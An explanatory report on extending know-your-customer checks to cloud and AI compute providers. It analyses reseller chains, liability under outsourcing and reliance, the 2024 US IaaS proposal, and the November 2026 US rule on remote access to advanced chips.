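# Passing customer verification duties to sub-contracted compute and cloud providers

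## The chain between a compute provider and its end user

Customer verification, also called know-your-customer or KYC, means establishing who a customer is, who owns or controls it and, in some schemes, what it will use a service for. Many countries require banks to do this to combat money laundering and terrorist financing. Since 2021 the US government has been trying to extend the practice to companies that rent out computing power, including the large groups of specialised processors used to train AI models. These companies often sell through intermediaries or lease capacity from other firms, so the company with the legal duty to check may never deal with the person using the processors. Lawmakers have to decide whether another company in the chain may make the check, and which company is penalised if the check fails.

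Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, trace the American know-your-customer effort to three concerns. The oldest is hacking. Foreign attackers rent US servers, use them and move on to new ones, and if a reseller keeps no record of its customers, investigators have no name to pursue. President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write identification rules in January 2021, shortly after the SolarWinds breach, in which Russia-linked hackers entered US government networks partly through Microsoft's cloud services. The second concern is export controls. From October 2022 the United States barred Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could still rent the same chips remotely. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, noted that US cloud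 providers did not then have to verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI computing. The third concern is oversight of AI itself. Training the most capable models takes so much computing power that the firms supplying it could tell a government who is doing the training.

These aims require different facts. An investigator tracing a hacker needs a real name. An export-control officer needs to know where the customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. A regulator watching AI development needs to know the size and nature of the computing job, even when the customer's paperwork is in order. A company that can supply one of these facts may be unable to supply another, so it matters a good deal which company in the chain has the duty to verify customers.

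### Who sells what to whom

A compute provider lets others use processors it owns or leases, usually over a network and often as infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, defines IaaS in its proposed rule *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) as a product that supplies processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources and lets customers run software of their choice. The customer typically controls the operating system and applications, and the provider controls most of the hardware. The definition covers part of a shared server, a whole machine for one customer, and free trials of either.

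A person using a chatbot is not buying infrastructure as a service (IaaS), because someone else chose the software. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) excludes services like chatbots from its definition of a compute provider. IaaS customers can use the same rented machines to host a shop's website or train a model, and the order form may not show which.

A reseller buys capacity from a compute provider and sells it to its own customers. A sub-contracted provider supplies the compute provider with capacity or facilities for serving those customers. The end user is the person or company that uses the computing power, however many intermediaries are involved.

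Resellers make it harder for a government to supervise AI developers through a few large compute providers, because each reseller brings in customers the large provider has never dealt with. Heim and colleagues argue that a government could reach many developers this way, since the providers able to support the most advanced AI are far fewer than banks and each typically serves several AI firms. The world IaaS market is also concentrated, with Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google together holding about two-thirds of a total of roughly $180 billion when Allison and Triolo wrote in 2024.

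The usual way to meet this duty is a customer identification program (CIP), a written procedure for collecting and verifying customers' identities. US banks must already have one, and the federal regulation in the eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks* requires it to suit the bank's size and type of business. When the customer is a company, its name and address reveal little about who is behind it, so the check must also cover the beneficial owner, the individual who ultimately owns or controls the company. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 proposal defined a beneficial owner as anyone who exercises substantial control over the customer or owns or controls at least 25 percent of it.

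### Four companies and three contracts

Suppose an AI developer rents 10,000 GPUs, the processors used for most AI training, from a reseller for ninety days. The reseller owns no machines; it has an account with a cloud provider and resells that provider's capacity. The cloud provider owns some of the GPUs and leases the others from a data-centre operator, which houses, powers and maintains them.

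Three contracts join these four companies. None of them joins the developer to the cloud provider or to the operator.

| Company | Has a contract with | Well placed to know | May not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer (end user) | Reseller | Its own owners, purpose, code and data | Who owns or houses the GPUs |
| Reseller | Developer, cloud provider | The developer's name, payment details and stated purpose | What the GPUs are actually running |
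| Cloud provider | Reseller, data-centre operator | The reseller's identity, the hours billed, the pattern of hardware use | Who the developer is |
| Data-centre operator (sub-contracted provider) | Cloud provider | Which machines are running and how much power they draw | That the reseller or the developer exists |

According to Heim and colleagues, compute providers have at least billing information and basic technical data on how their hardware is running. From these they could probably tell a large training run from other work and measure how much computing it used. They could not confirm finer details, such as the type of training data, without direct access to the customer's code and data. Measuring the computing is the easier task because, as Egan and Heim note, providers already bill by the chip-hour, which converts into a total number of operations. Heim and colleagues describe a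 provider that deals directly with an AI company and so knows both who the customer is and how much computing it used. A reseller between the two splits this information. The cloud provider in the example could report that someone used up to 21.6 million GPU-hours over the ninety days, but could not identify the user. The reseller could name the user but might have no view of the workload.

The contracts also affect who counts as a customer. The cloud provider's only customer is the reseller. If a law requires it only to verify "its customers", it can stop once it finds the reseller's papers in order, without examining the developer. Lawmakers who want further checks have to require them explicitly, as the American executive order of January 2021 did by asking for procedures to verify any foreign person acting as a "lessee or sub-lessee" of the service. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access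 Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) lists the same gap between the buyer on the contract and the beneficiary of the computing among the questions companies now have to answer under the US export rule of November 2026.

### Down to the reseller, up to the operator

Computing power flows down the chain from the operator's building to the developer. If the law puts a verification duty on the cloud provider, the provider can try to pass work up or down the chain.

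Passing verification down to the reseller makes sense for identity checks, because the reseller takes the order and the payment and can refuse the sale if the developer will not produce documents. But the reseller depends on sales for its income, may be a small firm with no compliance staff, and may be in a country whose courts will not enforce a foreign regulator's demands. The 2024 proposal ran into the last of these problems. Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), a US law firm, observed that it gave the federal government no direct means of enforcement against foreign resellers, and that a reseller that failed to comply risked losing its relationship with the provider. That threat is serious for a reseller with one supplier, but weaker if the reseller can open an account elsewhere.

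The operator is well placed to log power draw and hardware use, let an inspector in, or switch machines off, but badly placed to identify the end user. If a regulator or a chip supplier asks the operator who the end user is, the operator has to ask the cloud provider, which has to ask the reseller, which has to ask the developer, and the answer comes back along the same chain. Any party in the chain can withhold the answer, garble it or plead confidentiality.

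Governments have begun placing verification duties on the owners of hardware because they are easier to find than its users. One condition in a US licensing policy for chip exports to China and Macau, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, is that the company finally receiving the chips will run rigorous know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to prevent unauthorised remote use. A data-centre operator under such a condition has to learn about people several contracts away, but it will receive only the information its own customer agrees to share.

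### Who answers when the check fails

Suppose the developer gave the reseller forged ownership papers, the reseller accepted them, and the true owner is a company that no one in the chain may legally serve. Which company the regulator can punish depends on the legal basis for the reseller's check, and there are three main possibilities.

If the cloud provider outsourced the check, the reseller examined the developer in the cloud provider's name and under its procedure, and the law treats the failure as the cloud provider's own. British financial regulation follows this approach. The Joint Money Laundering Steering Group, which writes guidance for the UK financial industry, explains that a firm may apply its customer checks through an agent or outsourcing provider as long as the firm remains liable for any failure to apply them (JMLSG, 2025). Firms under the Financial Conduct Authority "cannot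 contract out of their regulatory responsibilities", whether the contractor works in the UK or abroad. Under this model, the regulator pursues the cloud provider, and the reseller faces only a breach of contract claim from the cloud provider, unless some other law applies to it.

In a reliance arrangement, the reseller checks the developer as its own customer, under its own legal duty, and the cloud provider accepts the result. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the international standards against money laundering, excludes outsourcing and agency from reliance in the interpretive note to its *Recommendation 17*, where it also expects the third party to have customer-check and record-keeping obligations already. American rules add further conditions. One rule, reproduced by BankersOnline, covers checks on the owners of corporate customers. It allows a financial institution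 to rely on another only if doing so is reasonable in the circumstances, the other institution has a federal regulator, and that institution signs a contract to send the first a certification every year.

When a check of this kind fails, the reseller is responsible for breaching its own duty, but the cloud provider may also be responsible. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) leaves ultimate responsibility with the institution that relied on another's check, though a national rule can excuse an institution that met every condition for doing so.

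Reliance also works less well in computing than in banking. One bank can rely on another's customer checks because both have the same duty to verify customers and both have supervisors. A reseller of GPU time normally has no such duty and no supervisor, so the cloud provider has no regulated check to rely on. A legislature would have to create the reseller's duty first.

The last arrangement is a law that binds the sub-contractor or reseller directly, so the regulator can punish that company without going through the cloud provider. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to bind US resellers directly, as IaaS providers in their own right, but to reach foreign resellers only through their suppliers. The 2026 export rule extends direct obligations to companies that hold advanced chips after export, including data-centre operators outside the United States, according to WilmerHale's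 *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A direct duty on one company need not relieve another, so the regulator can pursue both the reseller and the cloud provider if each broke a duty of its own. Enforcement is harder abroad, because a company with no staff or assets in the regulator's country may not pay a fine.

### What a contract can move

Companies that talk of "passing on" a verification duty may mean moving the task, the cost or the legal liability to the reseller. A contract can have the reseller's staff collect the documents and make the reseller pay if something goes wrong. Companies may also hope it will leave the regulator with no case against the cloud provider.

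A contract cannot by itself release the cloud provider from liability to the regulator, because it binds only the companies that sign it and the regulator has not signed. The regulator's claim comes from a statute or regulation, so a clause in which the reseller accepts all responsibility is no defence. This rule makes practical sense, because otherwise every company in the chain would pass the duty to the next until it reached the firm with the least to lose, perhaps a shell company set up for the purpose.

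The cloud provider can still pass much of the cost to the reseller. Suppose the regulator fines the provider $5 million and the reseller has promised to reimburse it. The provider recovers the full amount if the reseller has the money and the courts will enforce a promise to cover a penalty, which not all courts will. If the reseller has only $1 million, the provider bears the other $4 million. Reimbursement also cannot restore a lost export licence.

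The reseller's work may also affect whether the cloud provider broke the law at all. Some duties apply only to a party with "knowledge", which in US export control means actual knowledge of a fact or awareness of a high probability that it exists or will occur. A cloud provider that received a careful and plausible report on the developer is in a better position than one that asked nothing. But regulators also infer knowledge when a party consciously disregards facts it knows or wilfully avoids learning others, so a provider gains little by delegating the check to stay ignorant.

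Under US export law, companies may structure a transaction and delegate tasks as they like, but delegating "does not in and of itself relieve anyone of responsibility" (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Responsibilities of parties to the transaction*). For example, an exporter that hires a freight forwarder to handle the paperwork normally remains responsible for it.

The same regulation makes an exception for routed exports, in which the foreign buyer arranges the shipment through its own agent in the United States. By default, the American seller is the exporter and must determine whether the goods need a licence. If the buyer expressly accepts that responsibility in writing, its US agent becomes the exporter instead. One document can cover many transactions between the same buyer and seller. This private agreement shifts a public duty because the regulation gives it that effect. The seller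 still has to supply the technical classification of the goods on request, along with any information it knows will affect the licensing decision, and the controls on prohibited end uses and end users still apply to the transaction. A verification law would need a similar provision for a reseller's signature to release the cloud provider in the same way.

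## The 2024 US proposal to make cloud providers answer for foreign resellers

On 29 January 2024 the US Department of Commerce published draft rules, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), that would have extended customer verification to customers who buy through foreign resellers. The draft implemented two presidential orders. Executive Order 13984, issued by President Trump on 19 January 2021, required Commerce to make US IaaS providers verify their foreign customers and let it restrict accounts that foreign hackers use. Executive Order 14110, signed by President Biden on 30 October 2023, required Commerce to make US providers ensure that their foreign resellers verified customers. It also required Commerce to make US providers report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help in cyberattacks.

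The draft would have added sections 7.300 to 7.310 to Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, none of which is in force.

### What a US provider would collect and verify

Section 7.302 applies to every US IaaS provider, meaning any US person that offers an IaaS product. US persons include citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under US law (and their foreign branches) and anyone located in the United States. Commerce clarified that a foreign subsidiary of an American cloud company is not a US provider, after commenters argued that covering subsidiaries would exceed the 2021 order.

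Each provider must write and follow a customer identification program (CIP) suited to its size, products and risks. It begins by finding out whether the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. If they are, the rest of the rules do not apply to the account. If any of them is foreign, the provider must obtain:

- the legal name of an individual, or every name under which a company does business;
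- an address and the places from which the customer will use the service;
- for a company, the jurisdiction whose law it was formed under and the names of its beneficial owners;
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet address;
- an email address and telephone number;
- the internet addresses from which the customer uses or administers the account, with the date and time of each access.

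The draft requires providers to obtain all of this before opening an account, although access records exist only once the customer has started using the account. Commerce left out national identity numbers because it thought checking them would be unduly burdensome and unnecessary for verifying identity.

The provider must then verify the information it has collected, using documents, other methods or both. Its procedures must let it form a "reasonable belief" about who the customer is, so a provider that followed a sound procedure but was fooled by a good forgery would not necessarily have broken the rule. The program must also set out when the provider will refuse or close an account, and how far a customer may use an account while checks continue. Allowing use during checks is hard to reconcile with the instruction to verify customers before opening accounts, and Commerce asked for comments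 on whether to permit early access at all.

If five founders each own 20 percent of a developer, none of them meets the 25 percent test for beneficial ownership, so the provider would have to identify whoever exercises substantial control, a phrase the draft does not define. Indirect holdings are harder to assess. If someone owns half of a holding company that owns 40 percent of the developer, multiplying the shares gives her 20 percent, which is below the threshold. But if she controls the holding company, she arguably controls its whole 40 percent. The draft does not specify which figure to use.

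The test also identifies only individuals, which limits its use for export control. If the developer is a subsidiary of a listed foreign company with thousands of small shareholders, it may have no individual owner with a 25 percent stake. The provider would learn where the developer was incorporated and who runs it, but the list of required information doesn't include the parent company or the location of its headquarters.

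Providers must keep the information they collect, a copy or description of the documents, the results of other checks and an account of how they resolved discrepancies. They must keep these records for at least two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it. Every year they must certify to Commerce that they have reviewed and updated the program. The certification lists all foreign resellers and gives the number of foreign-held accounts still unverified, with the date the provider will close each one if verification keeps failing. Commerce can demand a copy of the program, tell the provider to correct it and request an audit.

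### What the provider must ensure about a foreign reseller

The draft defines a foreign reseller as a foreign person who has set up an IaaS account to supply IaaS products, in whole or in part, to a third party. This covers both a large authorised distributor and a small hosting firm that rents one server and divides it among its customers. It probably does not cover a software company that rents servers to run its own application, because the company's customers cannot run their own choice of software on those servers.

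A US provider that sells through such a company would have these duties under sections 7.303 to 7.305:

1. Before supplying a new foreign reseller, notify Commerce that the reseller has a customer identification program (CIP) in place.
2. Ensure that the reseller maintains and follows the program, which must meet the same standards for verifying identity and keeping records as the provider's own.
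3. Keep a copy of the program and hand it to Commerce within ten calendar days of a request.
4. Collect from the reseller, every year, the information needed for the certification and file it with Commerce.
5. On receiving evidence that the reseller has no working program, or is making no good-faith effort to prevent malicious use, take steps to close its account and report any malicious activity to the relevant authorities.
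6. End the relationship within 30 calendar days if the provider knows that the reseller has not fixed the problem, or if continuing would otherwise raise the risk of malicious use.

The word "ensure" sets a high standard. For the separate reports on AI training in section 7.308, a provider only has to make "all reasonable efforts" to see that its foreign resellers comply. Section 7.303 has no such qualification, so a provider could write the duty into its contract, read the reseller's program and still violate the rule if the reseller's staff ignored it. The draft does not specify audits or inspections, but a cautious provider would want a contractual right to both, and to terminate quickly.

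The 30-day limit is badly drafted. In its introduction to the rule, the Department of Commerce wrote that the provider must end the relationship within 30 days of receiving evidence of a failure. But the regulation itself requires termination only once the provider knows that the reseller has not remedied the failure, and it does not specify when the 30 days begin. A provider could read this as giving the reseller time to repair its program first. The provider could not gain time by declining to investigate, because the draft uses the export-control definition of knowledge, which includes deliberate avoidance of facts.

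The proposed rule is also inconsistent about checks after an account opens. Section 7.303(b) requires the reseller's program to include periodic re-verification and a procedure for learning of new beneficial owners. Section 7.303(e), which sets out what the provider must ensure, omits both. A buyer could exploit this gap by having an unobjectionable company open the account, then buying that company a month later.

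The draft does not require a foreign reseller to give the US provider its customers' names, except in the AI-training reports. Commerce would receive a written procedure and some statistics, and the customer files would stay with the reseller. An American investigator tracing a hacker would know that a file should exist, but would still need the reseller's cooperation or a foreign court's help to obtain it. The proposal therefore does more about resellers that keep no records than about records that US legal process cannot reach.

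### American resellers, second resellers and data-centre operators

The draft treats an American reseller as an IaaS provider. A company that only resells may adopt the program of the provider it buys from, if that provider agrees, so a small firm does not have to write its own procedure. The reseller must still check its own customers and file its own certification, and the draft does not make the provider responsible for those checks.

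The same rule applies however many American resellers are in the chain. Each must verify the company it sells to, and the last must verify the developer.

It is less certain how the rule would apply to chains of foreign resellers. Suppose a US provider sells to a reseller in Singapore, which sells to a reseller in Malaysia. In its introduction to the rule, the Department of Commerce described a foreign reseller as someone with an account with a US provider, which would exclude the Malaysian company. The definition in the regulation requires only an IaaS account and doesn't specify which provider it must be with. Section 7.303 also applies to providers that "contract with, enable, or otherwise allow" foreign resale, and the 2021 order mentioned sub-lessees. This wording could mean that the US provider must ensure that both companies run customer identification programs. On the narrower reading,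 the required checks stop once the Singapore company has verified the Malaysian one as its customer, so a developer could be hidden by adding one more foreign company to the chain.

A data-centre operator's duties under the draft depend on what it supplies. An operator that provides only a building, power and cooling for the cloud provider's own machines supplies no computing resource, so it falls outside the definition of IaaS. But the definition also covers the rental of whole machines, so an American operator that leases them to a cloud company could itself be an IaaS provider, with the cloud company as its reseller. If the cloud company is American and American-owned, the operator has little left to verify. If the cloud company is foreign, the operator becomes the US provider responsible for a foreign reseller's customer verification program. A foreign operator working outside the United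 States has no duty under the draft because it is not a US person.

### The four companies under the draft

In the earlier example, a developer rents 10,000 GPUs for ninety days through a reseller. If the developer is foreign and the cloud provider is American, the reseller's nationality changes who has to do what.

| | American reseller | Foreign reseller |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the developer | The reseller, under its own legal duty | The reseller, because the cloud provider must require it |
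| What the cloud provider checks | Whether the reseller and its owners are US persons | The reseller's identity and owners, and its verification program |
| Who certifies to Commerce | The reseller | The cloud provider, on the reseller's behalf |
| Who holds the developer's file | The reseller | The reseller, outside the United States |
| Whom Commerce would normally pursue | The reseller | The cloud provider |

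When the reseller is American, the cloud provider can largely leave customer verification to the reseller. The reseller must establish who the developer is and who owns it before opening the account. If it accepts crudely forged ownership papers without checking them properly, the reseller is in breach. The cloud provider would be liable only for its own violations, such as knowingly helping the reseller evade the rule.

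The cloud provider first verifies a Singapore reseller and its owners, as it would any foreign customer. It then obtains the reseller's program, notifies Commerce and opens the account. It does not examine the developer's documents. If the reseller has a good program and follows it but is fooled by an excellent forgery, the cloud provider has a strong argument that it did what section 7.303 requires.

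Suppose that on day 20 of the rental the cloud provider learns that the reseller has never checked its customers' identity documents. If the reseller does nothing and the 30 days run from that discovery, the provider must cut it off by day 50. The developer then loses the last 40 days of its rental, or 9.6 million of its 21.6 million GPU-hours. The reseller's other customers also lose access, including those with nothing to hide. The provider will hesitate to cut off a valuable sales channel, so the penalty for keeping the reseller matters.

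### Penalties, special measures and exemptions

Section 7.309 makes it a violation to keep dealing with a foreign reseller that has no working program. The maximum civil penalty is $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the underlying transaction if that is greater. If the cloud provider in the example charged the reseller $2 per GPU-hour, the rental would be worth $43.2 million and the maximum penalty would be $86.4 million. Wilful violations are crimes punishable by fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to twenty years in prison.

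Some of these provisions apply to anyone, including a person who knowingly causes a violation or makes a false statement to Commerce through someone else. A foreign reseller that gave its US provider a fictitious program to file could therefore be liable, though Commerce might struggle to collect the penalty.

The "special measures" in section 7.307 would give Commerce more power over foreign resellers. It could forbid or restrict accounts, including reseller accounts, across all US providers, so a reseller could lose access to the whole American market rather than to a single supplier. A measure could cover one foreign person with a pattern of using US IaaS products for malicious cyber activity, or of offering products that others use that way. It could also cover people in a country where a significant number of foreign persons do either.

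Special measures would require evidence of malicious cyber activity, so they would not reach a reseller with a worthless customer verification program if its customers only trained models. The proposal is also inconsistent about when a measure takes effect. One paragraph imposes it as soon as Commerce issues its determination, another gives providers at least 180 days before they must act, and the introduction to the rule sets the determination's effective date at 30 days after publication. A measure would last up to 365 days unless Commerce extended it.

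Under section 7.306, a provider could ask Commerce for an exemption from the identification duties. It would need a program to detect and stop abuse by watching for warning signs such as unusual account activity or suspicious identity papers. Commerce would consider the program's strength, the provider's oversight of its resellers, its cooperation with investigators and whether it shares threat information with other companies. Commerce could also exempt a provider for one named foreign reseller. An exempt provider would monitor customers' activity instead of verifying their identities. It would still have to file the AI-training reports, and Commerce could revoke the exemption at any time.

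### The dispute over customer information

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade association of cloud, hosting, data-centre and domain-name companies, asked Commerce to withdraw the proposal, partly because of its effect on resellers. The company that owns the machines may have no reason to hold the end customer's contact or payment details. Resellers also guard their customer lists, and a supplier that obtained one could sell to those customers directly. The Coalition feared that the draft would force resellers to hand over the lists so that their suppliers could comply.

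The objection is broader than the draft's text supports. The draft defines a customer as someone who contracts with an IaaS provider for an account, so the cloud provider's customer is the reseller. An American reseller keeps its own customer files and is responsible for them. A foreign reseller must supply its written program and figures for the annual certification, but not its customer list. The Coalition also complained that the draft does not define "reseller", although section 7.301 defines it.

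The Coalition's case is stronger on three points. First, a written program does not prove that anyone follows it, so a provider that must "ensure" compliance will want to inspect some of the reseller's files. The draft limits the sharing of those files with third parties, and the reseller will resist sharing them for commercial reasons. Second, any AI-training report from a foreign reseller would pass through the cloud provider and include the customer's name, address and payment details. Third, the Department of Commerce suggested in its introduction that a provider may skip verification of an American customer's account unless the customer resells part of it to a foreign person. Read literally, that could lead the cloud provider to look for the foreign buyers behind an American reseller, duplicating the reseller's work, although the regulation itself contains no such condition.

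The main difficulty is that the cloud provider would be responsible for a reseller's checks but would have no right to see the records. A contractual right to inspect those records would reduce this problem. An independent auditor could do the inspection and report only whether the checks were adequate, so that the provider would not see the reseller's customer list. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition instead asked for duties to be divided more finely among companies at different points in the chain.

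It also proposed limiting "reseller account" to accounts bought for resale with the provider's express authorisation. This would exclude companies that build other products on rented servers, but also customers that resell capacity without telling their provider, whom an investigator would most want to find.

Commerce had received more favourable comments on an earlier notice in 2021. Many of the 21 comments supported record-keeping duties across a broad range of providers, and commenters generally supported verifying all prospective customers. According to the Coalition, the Motion Picture Association wanted a definition wide enough to include web hosting and domain registration. These comments predate the 2023 order, so they do not address the foreign-reseller duty as Commerce later drafted it.

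Some of the same commenters doubted that verification would stop capable hackers, who can use stolen identities. A presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security also concluded, in a September 2023 report that the Internet Infrastructure Coalition quoted at length, that identity checks were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers and might enlarge the market for false credentials. This is a serious objection to verification as a defense against hacking, but a weaker one when the customer is a company training a large model. Training takes thousands of GPUs for weeks, and payment on that scale is harder to hide behind a stolen credit card.

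The two sides' cost estimates also differed widely. The Department of Commerce estimated that collecting and verifying one new customer's information would take twenty minutes and cost $39. The Coalition cited a 2022 survey in which banks spent between $500 and $4,500 on each customer review. Bank reviews usually cover more than identity, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but twenty minutes looks optimistic for a foreign company with several layers of owners.

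The Commerce Department estimated that each US provider would spend 120 hours of a manager's time and ten hours of a lawyer's teaching its foreign resellers the requirements, at a one-off cost of $15,730. It did not know how many foreign resellers there were, because providers treat that as confidential, so its estimate is the same for a provider with one foreign reseller as for a provider with hundreds. It also left out the resellers' own compliance costs, since those would fall on foreign companies.

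### What remains of the proposal

Commerce took comments until 29 April 2024. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a public database of AI laws and policies, listed the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy dated 18 March 2025. No final rule appears to have followed, so American cloud providers have no duty under this proposal to ask foreign resellers who their customers are.

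President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. This removed the instructions to require reports on AI training and to make US providers ensure that foreign resellers verify their customers. The reseller instruction was the basis for section 7.303. Executive Order 13984 was not revoked with it and appears to remain in force. It supports the parts of the draft on verifying foreign customers, treating American resellers as providers and imposing special measures.

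Commerce might try to keep the foreign-reseller duty by relying on the 2021 order alone. That order required rules on verifying foreign sub-lessees, and the draft's formal statement of legal authority cites it but omits the 2023 order. However, Commerce attributed the duty to the 2023 order when it explained the proposal, and a provider challenging a final rule would quote that explanation. The president could restore the missing instruction with a new order, because the revocation did not affect the underlying statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

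## The 2026 US export rule and the customer's customer

The 2024 proposal would have worked through American cloud providers and their contracts with resellers, whereas the US export rule of November 2026 works through the hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) makes suppliers of advanced chips find out whom a foreign data centre serves, and it can require a licence from whoever holds the chips afterwards. The interim final rule took effect on publication, on 19 November 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives 19 January 2027 as the deadline for public comments.

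Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had been renting them abroad. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand grew to meet this demand, and these countries became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, according to an article in the National Law Review (2026). The bureau announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that government agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

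### The licence requirement and its threshold

The rule adds section 744.24 to the Export Administration Regulations, which govern American exports of commercial goods with possible military uses. A company now needs a licence to export or re-export advanced AI chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it has knowledge that they are going to a data centre that provides or will provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP of computing to certain customers. The requirement also covers related software and technology, and servers containing the chips. None of the usual licence exceptions applies.

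The bureau reviews applications case by case, so it may grant a licence. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the bureau adopted the same approach in January 2026 for exporters that meet strict conditions and want to export some chips, including Nvidia's H200, directly to China.

The restricted customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries. The list has 22 members, including China, Russia and Iran. The 2024 proposal was based on identifying individual owners, so it could have missed a subsidiary of a Chinese company with many shareholders. Under section 744.24, that subsidiary is a restricted customer wherever it is incorporated.

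Total processing performance (TPP) is the US export-control measure of a chip's computing capacity. It is twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, multiplied by the numbers' length in bits. Nvidia's H100 performs up to about 989.5 trillion such operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips, so it takes 758 H100s to cross the threshold of 12,000,000.

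The bureau did not translate the threshold into hardware, but the National Law Review article did:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 GPU | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X GPU | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 GPU | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 GPU | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 GPUs) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 GPUs) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

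TPP measures how fast the chips can work, so the threshold doesn't depend on how long the customer uses them. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s for a year gets about 6.1 million GPU-hours and stays under it. A company that rents 800 for one day gets 19,200 GPU-hours and exceeds it, unless the bureau reads a minimum duration into the rule. Thresholds based on the total operations in a training run would rank the first customer above the second.

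Earlier American policy was looser. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, on terms that varied by destination, and would have controlled exports of some AI models' weights. A customer could have received 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the 2026 rule formally removes most of it.

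In its May 2025 guidance, the bureau directed exporters' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts. If an H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 10 megawatts would run roughly 7,100 of them. The 10-megawatt figure describes the whole data centre, whereas section 744.24 counts only the capacity available to restricted customers. A site with 100,000 H100s can therefore need a licence if 758 of them are available to those customers.

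Splitting the chips between buildings does not necessarily reduce the capacity that counts under the rule, which adds up capacity across "linked data centers". These are sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, and a digital link between them is enough. A Chinese customer with 400 H100s in Japan and 400 in Australia has access to about 12.7 million TPP if the sites are linked. Because cloud providers routinely move work between sites, Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the capacity that serves restricted customers.

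It is less clear whether unrelated customers count together. WilmerHale describe the total as the access that all restricted companies receive at a site, but the bureau's introduction refers to access for "an entity" in one passage and for "companies" in another. If two unrelated Chinese firms each rent 400 H100s from one data centre, they exceed the threshold when counted together but fall well below it when counted separately. A cautious operator would count them together.

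### Access through an intermediary

If a rule covered only a data centre's direct customers, a Chinese company could easily avoid it by renting through a reseller. Section 744.24 therefore covers both direct and indirect access, and computing supplied "to or for" a restricted company. Adding a reseller does not remove the need for a licence, though it may keep companies further up the chain from learning that they need one.

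The word "for" also extends the rule to companies that never log in to the machines. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) interprets the rule as requiring a licence when someone uses the access to train or supply models for restricted companies. Suppose a Singaporean AI firm with no Chinese owners rents 2,000 H100s from a data centre to train a model commissioned by a Chinese bank. The firm's identity papers and ownership are in order, but the work is for the bank, so the data centre needs a licence if it knows about the arrangement. To find out, it would have to ask what the computing is for.

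It is unclear what counts as "supply". A developer might run one model for customers in fifty countries, including a few Chinese companies. A natural reading would count only the capacity that serves those companies, but the data centre operator cannot see how the developer divides its machines among users. The developer could estimate the share from its own records, but everyone above it in the chain would have to trust that estimate.

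### What a chip supplier must learn from a data centre

A supplier needs a licence only if it has knowledge of the restricted use, but Note 3 to section 744.24(a)(1) makes it risky to avoid asking questions. To show that it lacks knowledge, the supplier must obtain information about the foreign data centre's own customer checks and be able to give it to the bureau. If the data centre declines or is unable to provide enough information, the supplier has a red flag that "presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'" unless it resolves the doubt before proceeding.

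The presumption applies equally to a data centre that can't disclose customer information because it has promised confidentiality and to one that refuses because it is hiding a Chinese tenant. The supplier could try to resolve the doubt with other evidence, such as an independent audit or a signed statement from the cloud provider, but it bears the risk that the bureau will find the evidence inadequate.

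This arrangement resembles reliance in financial regulation, but the data centre may have no supervisor. Note 3 describes what the bureau expects a supplier to collect, but does not guarantee that a supplier who does so will avoid liability.

The required checks go further than the licence requirement, which depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. The data centre must also check whether people or companies in the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control a customer. The bureau said it wanted to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs.

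Suppose a Chinese company turns its Singapore AI unit into a separate firm, keeps 40 percent of the shares and still chooses the directors. The new firm can claim a Singapore headquarters and no Chinese parent, but the ownership check would give the supplier a reason to doubt the claim. The same check would also flag a Singaporean firm with a passive Chinese investor holding 5 percent. The wording has no minimum percentage, so the supplier has to judge which findings matter.

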